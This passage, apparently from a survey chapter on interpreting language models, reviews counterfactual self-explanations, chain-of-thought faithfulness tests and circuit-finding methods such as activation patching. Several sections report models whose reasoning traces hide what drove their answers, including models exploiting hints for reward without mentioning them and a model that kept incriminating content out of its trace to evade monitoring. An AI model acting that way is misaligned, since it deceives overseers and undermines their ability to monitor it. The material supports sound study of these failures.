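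To measure both failures, Mayne and colleagues used three tasks with so few possible inputs (1,600 to 1,936) that they could run each model on all of them. The models predicted income from age and education, house prices from four features, and heart disease from four. Since the researchers knew every prediction, they could find the smallest edit that really changed the answer, which is almost impossible for free text. An edit was valid if the model gave the other answer when it saw the edited input in a new conversation. Its excess distance was

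$$d(x,x')-d(x,x^*)$$

where $x^*$ is the closest input that changes the answer. The distance averages the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's range, so an excess of 1 would span the entire dataset.

The table shows some of the results for house prices, first when the model could make any edit and then when the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work.

| Model | Valid, any edit | Excess distance | Valid, smallest edit | Excess distance |
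|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.41 | 10% | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 78% | 0.30 | 21% | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 99.9% | 0.37 | 18% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.38 | 19% | 0.05 |
| o3 | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |

With no limit on the size of the edit, the models mostly found valid edits by making extreme changes. When o3 had to describe a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house in 46% of cases. When the models were asked for the smallest edit, they usually changed too little to alter the output. The small excess distances in the last column cover only valid edits, which tended to come from inputs close to the boundary. Across all seven models and three tasks, the models found a smallest valid edit 2.9% of the time when they weren't asked for one and 14.9% of the time when they were.

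Mayne and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the models' predictions were too unstable to have a clear boundary. When they reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its invalid edits stayed invalid in every version. They also ruled out an inability to calculate the distance, since o3 picked the closest of four inputs in all 1,000 trials. A more likely cause is that the models don't predict their own answers. The researchers found no explicit attempt to do so in 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces, and instructing it to try raised validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

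Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, got more encouraging results with ordinary text. Ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with one billion to more than 70 billion parameters, classified film reviews or judged whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then edited the text to change its own answer and classified the edited text. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. That trend can't continue for long, since the six doublings from one to 64 billion parameters already add 72 points.

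The two studies are compatible. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear benefit from more capable models, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters. They could also compare each edit with the best possible one, while Kalyvas and colleagues measured only how close the edited text was to the original. A review's sentiment may also be easier to flip, because a model can replace "terrible" with "great" without knowing exactly where its own decision boundary lies.

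The trade-off between size and success appeared here too. When prompted to identify the key evidence before editing, the models made smaller edits that overlapped more with the words human annotators had marked as evidence, but these edits changed the answer less often. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that such prompts can make explanations look better without making them more faithful. Part of the drop in success may be due to the size of the edits, since smaller edits are less likely to change any answer.

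A model's own counterfactual is therefore best used as the starting point for a search. In the heart disease example, running the model once at a pressure of 110 shows whether the claim is true. If it is, and the answer changes only once between 110 and 135, at most five more runs will find the exact pressure at which it changes.

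## Explanations that the model writes itself

Most people who use a chatbot see the model's own written account of its answer, rather than an attribution score or an edited prompt. Many researchers treat this text as an explanation too. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Such text is usually plausible, because models learn to write from text that people wrote for other people. It may still be unfaithful, and researchers have several ways to test this.

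### Traces, summaries and justifications

Users may see three kinds of text that look similar. A reasoning trace is what the model writes before its final answer. A summary is a shorter account of that trace. A post-hoc justification is an argument for the answer, written after it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, observe that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries, whereas DeepSeek R1 shows the full trace.

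The three texts can come from different models. For an experiment by Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers and the traces, GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries and DeepSeek V3 wrote the justifications. A summary can also leave out a step or tidy up a faulty one, so a reader can't use it to check the trace.

All three are strings of predicted tokens. If the prompt is $x$, the trace $r$, the answer $a$ and the justification $e$, and one model writes them in that order, then

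$$P(r,a,e\mid x)=P(r\mid x)\;P(a\mid x,r)\;P(e\mid x,r,a)$$

Each factor is a product of next-token probabilities, like the probability of any other text. A summary is another string that some model generates with $r$ in its prompt. The formula does not require $r$ or $e$ to describe the computation that produced $a$.

The trace can still influence the answer, because $r$ appears in the second factor. Attention heads at the answer's position can read from every token of the trace. Writing a trace also lets the model do more sequential steps than the fixed number of layers allows in a single run. To work out 7 + 8 × 2, for example, it can write "16" in one run and add 7 in a later one. A justification can't influence the answer, because the model writes it afterwards. It can be accurate only if the network uses the same information to write it as it used to answer.

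Training does little to make the trace accurate. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers typically train a reasoning model. The model generates a trace and an answer, a program checks the answer but not the trace, and the developers adjust the model to make outputs with correct answers more likely. DeepSeek trained R1 further to stop its traces from mixing English and Chinese, which made them easier to read but not necessarily more faithful.

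### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they gave models difficult reasoning tasks from a collection called BIG-Bench Hard and added a misleading cue to the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but their reasoning didn't mention the cues.

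In later versions, researchers ask the model each question with and without a hint, and keep the cases where the hint changed the answer. The score is the share of those cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models this way, using six kinds of hint and multiple-choice questions from MMLU (school and university subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The traces that left it out were longer on average. Chen and colleagues also found that when models learned to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning, their traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

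Young then ran 12 open-weight models on 498 questions from the same two sources. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates also varied with the kind of hint. Traces acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency in 35.5% of cases and hints that appealed to the user's opinion in 53.9%. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A high score on one kind of hint is therefore weak evidence of a high score on another.

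The scores also depend on who or what judges whether a trace acknowledges a hint. Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. That variation is too small to explain the gap between 40% and 90%, but it could account for small differences between models.

A trace can mention a hint that the answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the trace referred to the hint and the answer did not, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. A keyword search also counts traces in which the model mentions the hint only to dismiss it, so these figures overstate how often the traces acknowledged the hint's influence. They still suggest that someone who reads only the answer will miss influences that the trace reveals.

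When a trace fails the test, it omits something that affected the answer, but the written steps may still have had an effect. A hint can act through either of the first two factors in the formula. It may change $P(a\mid x,r)$, so the model picks the hinted option whatever the trace contains. Or it may change $P(r\mid x)$, so the model writes an argument for the hinted option and the answer follows from that argument. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* interprets the experiment by Turpin and colleagues as evidence against a simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the trace. That interpretation is right if similar traces led to different answers, but an omitted hint alone doesn't show which factor the hint changed.

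*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that the test is too strict because it assumes that a step-by-step narrative could capture the network's entire computation. Every explanation has to leave something out, as Jacovi and Goldberg said. The objection is convincing for minor influences, but less so when the omitted hint reversed the answer, because that is what a user would most want to know.

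Passing the test shows even less, because the trace mentioned only one influence that the researchers had planted, and there may be others that nobody thought to look for.

### Cutting or corrupting the trace

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the trace at all by altering the trace. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut off each trace, usually three to six sentences long, after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer at that point.

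The full trace changed more than 60% of the answers on algebra word problems, but less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. On the easiest of these sets, the model scored 96% with or without a trace.

The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning traces. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two figures and got the correct answer, 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model continued from the false number and got 6%. This was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

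If the answer changes, the text of the trace influenced it. The model therefore had not already settled on its answer, but the trace may still be incomplete. For example, an argument that the model wrote because of a hint could pass this test and fail the previous one. If the answer stays the same, the model may have settled on it before writing the trace. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that the trace could still be accurate if the network happened to go through the same steps internally.

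Two further experiments tested for hidden uses of the trace. Replacing it with rows of dots did not raise accuracy above the level with no trace, so the extra computation alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording the trace left accuracy about the same, so its exact wording probably did not carry hidden useful information. Both results come from a 2023 model whose traces were about four sentences long, and they may not hold for current models that write pages.

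The test also partly measures how capable the model is. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, the 13-billion-parameter model in Lanham and colleagues' experiments depended on its traces more than the other models, which ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. A large model may not use its trace on an easy question because it can answer correctly without it.

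### Changing the question

Hints are artificial, so other researchers change part of the question itself. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give the example of two patients whose records differ only in age. If a model predicts heart disease for only one of them, age caused the difference, and an explanation that doesn't mention age is unfaithful. Matton and colleagues (2025) altered whole concepts in this way and, as Mayne and colleagues report, found models less faithful on ethical questions.

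An explanation can pass this test just by listing every item in the record. Altering one concept at a time also misses cases where two concepts matter only together. The altered questions may also be unrealistic. When Mayne and colleagues applied Matton's method to breast cancer records, some of the altered records were medically inconsistent.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used 4,834 pairs of ordinary yes/no questions in which the second reverses the first. For example, one question asks whether film A came out later than film B, and the other asks whether B came out later than A. Exactly one answer in each pair should be "yes". They asked 15 models every question ten times.

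For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered "no", this time reasoning that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In 200 runs of each question, it answered "no" 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

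To exclude random slips, Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The errors also had to favour the same answer, "yes" or "no", as the model's responses to similar questions. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude Haiku 3.5, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model whose traces omitted three quarters of Chen and colleagues' hints, had only two unfaithful pairs (0.04%) when it wrote a short trace first.

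Failing this test shows that the two traces can't both describe one stable way of answering. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the model leans towards "yes" or "no" and then writes an argument to match. They found that its internal activations partly revealed the leaning before the trace began. But they call the evidence preliminary, because reversing a question might also lead the model to recall different facts. Passing shows only that the answers were consistent, since a model with an undisclosed preference that affects both questions consistently would pass every time.

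### Predicting other answers

These tests check for omissions and contradictions. Mayne and colleagues instead measure what a reader can learn from an explanation. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answer questions about health, business and ethics, each with two possible answers, and explain their choices. A second model, the predictor, received a question and the first model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to a similar question, usually about a real record that differed in at most two features. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it.

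The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) measures how much explanations improve a predictor's accuracy, as a share of the largest possible improvement. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, it gains 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the NSG is 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%, averaged over five predictors. Explanations raised accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points.

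Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for the original and replacement explanations.

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
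| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than another model's did, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage was small, since another model's explanation provided about 88 to 95% of the benefit. Most of what the predictors learned was therefore not specific to the model they were predicting. The comparison also does not rule out that an outsider who had studied many of the model's answers could explain it equally well.

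The averages also hide some bad failures. Between 5 and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors went wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the principle evidently hadn't decided its first answer.

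These results fit the earlier finding that models rarely identify the smallest edit that would change their answer. An explanation that emphasizes age can help predict the model's answers for many patients without giving the exact age at which the answer changes.

People may gain less from these explanations than predictor models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference of about 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use such cases to show how a persuasive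 detail can distract people from what determines the model's answer.

A high score on this test means that the explanation contains usable information about how the model behaves on similar inputs, but the explanation may still misdescribe the mechanism. For example, an explanation that describes adding numbers by carrying digits lets a reader predict all of the model's correct sums, even if the network adds them differently, as researchers found in one such case. A good explanation can also score low if the model answers at random or the predictor misreads the text. Mayne and colleagues estimated that, because Qwen3-32B's answers vary between runs, even a perfect predictor would reach only 77.8% on this scale. The model scored 35.6%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

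### Whether to read a trace as thought

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that nobody should present traces to users as a record of thinking. DeepSeek drew attention to moments when R1 wrote "aha", as if it had suddenly understood something. But after the model writes a token, the only change in the network's next run is that its input contains that token too. Traces resemble the notes people make when they work on a problem, but this doesn't show that the tokens serve the same purpose. Kambhampati and colleagues also survey studies that checked whether traces lead logically to their solutions, and report that they often don't. They don't object to research into how the tokens help the model.

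The point about "aha" is weaker than it may seem, because one more token can matter a great deal. For example, once "16" is in the text, the rest of the sum becomes easier. Their stronger argument is that training rewards correct answers, not correct traces, so a trace could help the model for reasons that aren't apparent from reading it.

Whether a model's trace discloses what influenced its answer may depend on how much the model needs the trace to reach that answer. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad rather than a narrative. METR noticed that the hints in earlier tests were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. A model could also guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question without using the hint, in which case its trace would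 have nothing to disclose.

METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B maths problems that they couldn't solve, each with a whole number as its answer. It added clues of varying difficulty, some of which took several steps to decode. METR counted a reasoning trace as faithful if it mentioned the clue or contained every major step from the clue to the answer. For the clue "7 + 8 * 2", a trace would pass if the model wrote that it had seen the calculation in a dream and then worked it out, although this misreports where the calculation came from.

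Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing a trace, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly failed to reveal the clue. Traces often omitted simple clues, but another model that read the problem, the trace and the answer could still usually tell whether a clue had been involved. It caught 99.3% of such cases and correctly cleared 96.2% of the rest. If only 100 of 10,000 answers relied on a clue, however, it would catch about 99 of them and raise about 376 false alarms.

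METR and Kambhampati et al. agree that a trace is not a transcript of thought, but they differ on whether its content is informative. METR's experiment is good evidence for the limited claim that when these models needed written steps to reach the answer, the steps were nearly always there and readable. However, METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often. Decoding a clue is also a short task with a definite result. Recommending one of two drugs may need no written steps, so the trace could omit the reason for the choice.

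A developer can check whether a model needs its reasoning trace by having it answer the same question many times without one. If it reliably gives the same answer, the trace was not needed, and readers have less reason to believe that the trace shows how the model reached its answer. If the model reaches that answer only with the trace, some of the computation must have gone through the written tokens.

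This reassurance also depends on the model not shaping its trace to mislead a reader. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had more control over its trace and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

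## Tracing a prediction through the model's components

A model's written explanation of its answer may not match the computation that produced the answer. Anyone with a copy of the network can examine that computation by measuring what each component adds to a logit or by copying activations from one run into another. Researchers have used these methods to find circuits, including the one that produces the model's answer to the Mary and John prompt. The results depend heavily on how the experimenter sets up the comparison.

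### Reading the residual stream

Since the logit of "Mary" is a sum with one term for each component, so is its lead over the logit of "John". Leaving out constants, that lead is

$$\ell_{\text{Mary}}-\ell_{\text{John}}=\sum_c\frac{o_c\cdot(u_{\text{Mary}}-u_{\text{John}})}{s}$$

Here $o_c$ is the vector that component $c$ added at "to", $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ are the two names' columns in the unembedding matrix, and $s$ is the scale of the final layer normalisation. Researchers call this split direct logit attribution. In an invented example, one head contributes 2, a second 1.5, a third −1 and all the other components together 0.5, for a total of 3.

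Each term measures only a component's direct contribution to the difference between the two names. A head that causes later heads to attend to "Mary" can be essential and still have a term near zero. The terms also don't predict what happens when a component is removed, because removal changes $s$ and later components may respond. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites an experiment in which other components made up for about 70% of a removed component's contribution. At that rate, removing the first head in the example would lower the difference from 3 to 2.4, not to 1.

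The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. This gives a provisional prediction for each layer, so a user can see the layer at which "Mary" starts to rank above "John".

However, training fits the unembedding matrix to the output of the last layer, and earlier vectors may hold information in a form that the matrix doesn't turn into the right word. If "Mary" ranks low halfway through, the network may still have computed most of what it needs to predict it. For instance, some heads in GPT-2 small pass on the position of the first "John", which no token in the vocabulary represents. A high rank can also mislead, because later layers may ignore or overwrite what the lens shows.

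### Copying an activation from one run to another

Activation patching intervenes in the computation and measures the effect. The version that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe takes three runs. The program first runs the clean prompt and stores its activations. It then runs a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with "Mary" in place of the second "John", where the right answer is "John". Finally it runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one head, with the stored clean version. If $D$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the restored share is

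$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose $D$ is +3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 after patching one activation. The restored share is (0 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.5, so the patch moved $D$ halfway back to its clean-run value.

If one head passes its result to a second, the second head's clean activation already reflects the first head's output. Patching either one might restore the full difference, so the share that a head restores can't be read as its portion of the credit.

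Patching gives the experimenter more control than deleting a component. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Deleting an activation can damage any information the model has represented about the prompt, including that it is in English and that it concerns a location. Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and copying them from an Italian version changes only the language. But patching can't reveal a component that does the same thing on both prompts, however important it is.

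### How the set-up changes the result

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways to corrupt a prompt: swapping key words for similar ones, and adding random noise to the key words' embeddings. Earlier work with noise had suggested that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in feed-forward blocks in its early-middle layers. The peak effect in those layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

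Noise also disrupted the heads that copy "Mary" to the output in GPT-2 small. On clean prompts these heads put an average attention weight of 0.58 on "Mary", but with noise they put 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Restoring the heads that normally direct them recovered the whole logit difference after a word swap, but only 49% of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occurred in training, and they recommend swapping words where possible.

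The results also depend on which words are changed. Changing the second "John" missed most of the three heads that copy "Mary" to the output, while changing the first two names revealed all three with almost every technique.

The choice of metric also affects which heads patching finds. Some heads lower the logit of "Mary". If "Mary" has a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, patching in such a head can reduce it by at most 0.03, which is hard to tell from the ordinary variation between heads. The logit difference can keep falling even when the probability is near zero. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by swapping words, they missed one of two such heads using probability but found both using the logit difference.

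Their experiments only copied clean activations into corrupted runs. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that this tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If the answer requires both head A and head B, restoring only one in a corrupted run won't recover the answer, but corrupting one in a clean run will break it. If either head is enough, restoring one will recover the answer, but corrupting one will have no effect. An experimenter who patches one head at a time in only one direction can therefore miss both heads.

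### Induction heads

After the words "tulip seven brick tulip", many language models tend to predict "seven", because "seven" followed "tulip" the first time. Elhage and colleagues traced this behaviour to pairs of heads in different layers.

In the earlier layer, a previous-token head at "seven" attends one position back and adds information about "tulip" to the stream, so the vector at "seven" now records both words. In the later layer, an induction head operates at the second "tulip". Its matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ give a high score to a position whose preceding word was also "tulip", so most of its attention goes to "seven". The head then copies "seven" to the current position and raises the logit for "seven".

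An attention map of the induction head would show only the attention from "tulip" to "seven", not the earlier head that made it possible. To identify induction heads, researchers repeat sequences of random tokens and check whether a head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, the model can't be reproducing a phrase from its training data.

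### The circuit behind "Mary"

GPT-2 small uses induction heads for a different purpose in the Mary and John prompt. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the logits with path patching, which changes what one component sends to another without changing what it sends elsewhere. They sorted the circuit's 26 heads by role.

| Heads | Active at | Attend to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
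| Duplicate token | second "John" | first "John" | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Previous token | "went" | first "John" | record that "John" came before "went" |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | send the same signal as the duplicate token heads |
| S-inhibition | "to" | second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | "to" | "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
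| Negative name mover | "to" | "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | "to" | various names | take over if the name movers are missing |

Several experiments support these roles. To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of names through each head's $W_V$ and $W_O$ and then the unembedding matrix. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched the four S-inhibition heads, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John".

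They also altered the signal from the duplicate token and induction heads. Signalling a false position for the first "John" reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Signalling a different name in the same position had less than 8% of the effect of that patching. These heads therefore mainly pass on where the repeated name first appeared, not which name it is.

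Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. They replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences containing three different names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. They call this test faithfulness, but it is narrower than the term usually implies, because a circuit could produce the right output in a way the full model normally doesn't.

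A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer, within 0.1 of the full model. To distinguish the two circuits, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from each circuit and from the full model. When they removed random sets of heads or whole classes, the larger circuit behaved much more like the model than the smaller one did. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the larger circuit and the model, almost the entire original difference, so the larger circuit is incomplete too. It also leaves the feed-forward blocks unexplained, although the model fails at the task without all the blocks after the first layer.

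The biggest surprise was that removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because eight backup heads compensated. This experiment alone would have suggested that the name movers hardly matter. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

The circuit can also help predict when the model will fail. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, but the result is still good evidence for their account, because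 the equally long sentence about John did not raise the error rate.

### Automated search

Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work. ACDC automates part of it by repeatedly removing the connections whose loss changes the output least. That requires patching connections one at a time, which becomes too slow for large models. Attribution patching instead estimates every effect from gradients:

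$$\Delta m\approx(a_{\text{corrupted}}-a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is an activation in the clean run and $m$ is the logit difference. Like gradient times input, this is a linear approximation, so it also fails when the output doesn't respond linearly. EAP-IG, a version that scores connections, applies the same remedy by averaging the gradients over several points between the two prompts.

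*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for such methods. Each method produces circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. The distance score is the average gap between each circuit's logit difference and the full model's, as a fraction of the full model's, so 0 is a perfect match. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported on a competition that used the same benchmark. One team averaged the scores of four methods. Another discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data and improved how it selected from the rest.

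| Method | Mary and John task, GPT-2 small | Mary and John task, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Stable connections only | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Surprisingly, exact patching did much worse on Qwen than its approximations. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. They add that the effect of removing one connection may not predict that of removing many together, as we would expect given the backup heads. Scores are also worse on harder tasks. For Llama-3.1 8B, the best distance in their comparison was 0.01 on the Mary and John task but 0.18 on difficult school science questions.

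*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) presents a search that accounts for interactions between components. Across 12 model-task pairs, its closeness scores (one minus the distance) totaled 9.1 out of a possible 12, against 1.0 for a rival method. The rival did better on a second measure, which rewards circuits for favoring the right answer, even more strongly than the model does. A circuit can score higher than the model on this measure just by leaving out the negative name movers, so the measure is less useful for explaining what the model did.

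Of two circuits, the one that matches the model better on one test can still be the worse explanation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same search method. In 13 to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score on the usual faithfulness measure had worse held-out behaviour. For the search method EAP-IG, that rate rose from 24% to 46%, close to chance, when the test replaced activations outside the circuit with averages instead of activations from another prompt.

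Researchers now apply automated search to larger models. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, applies it to models of three to four billion parameters. But the search returns only a list of components and connections. Working out what those parts do still largely requires human analysis, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026).

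### When several circuits fit

Different circuits can match a model's behaviour equally well, so a match doesn't identify a unique mechanism. For example, if either of two heads is enough to produce an answer, a circuit with either one will match. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined a network small enough for every candidate circuit to be listed. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and each had several valid interpretations.

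Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a partly reassuring reply in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the main task, the models had to continue a repeated sequence, and the researchers varied how common its tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller experiment on matching verbs to their subjects showed the same pattern in all five models. Different circuits may therefore be different samples of one mechanism with redundant parts.

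To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests distinguished between them. They also found that many evaluations are too lenient. Keeping all of a selected component's outgoing connections, instead of only the selected ones, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion: the circuits it studied changed with defensible choices in the analysis and were not functionally interchangeable. The two results may be compatible, since Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and varied the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared two common ways of removing neurons, setting them to zero and replacing their values with those from another input, and the two gave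 completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high.

The evidence for the reassuring reply comes from two simple tasks and one search method. A single circuit shows that certain components can produce an answer under a particular test. To claim that they are *the* mechanism, researchers need to find the same core components with different inputs and different ways of removing the rest of the model.

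Heads may not be the right units for a circuit. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may span several layers. A label such as "name mover" may therefore describe only what a head does on one kind of sentence. This is one reason researchers also build circuits from features, which are properties of the input that the network represents.

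### Finding a fact and changing it

ROME edits facts at a layer chosen partly through causal tracing, a form of patching that adds noise to the subject of a sentence and restores activations from a clean run. This choice assumes that the best place to edit a fact is where patching suggests the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, could recall.

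Tracing located many of the facts outside the layers that people usually edit, yet editing the usual layers still worked. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of an edit was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

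Hase and colleagues report that the result also held for other localization methods, editing methods and models, so the use of noise to corrupt prompts, though questionable, doesn't seem to explain it. A better explanation is that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing measures which activations carry information about the fact during a run, whereas an edit only has to make the model give a new answer, which it can do by overriding that information at another layer.

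Hase and colleagues tested a version of this reply by making the editing task more like tracing. They added noise to the subject and edited the model to give the true answer anyway. Editing success was then related to the tracing effect, but the choice of layer still predicted it far better. They still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to study where a model stores facts. But their result rules out the popular practice of using edits to confirm tracing results, because an edit can succeed at a layer where tracing found little sign of the fact.

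## Finding features inside the model and linking them

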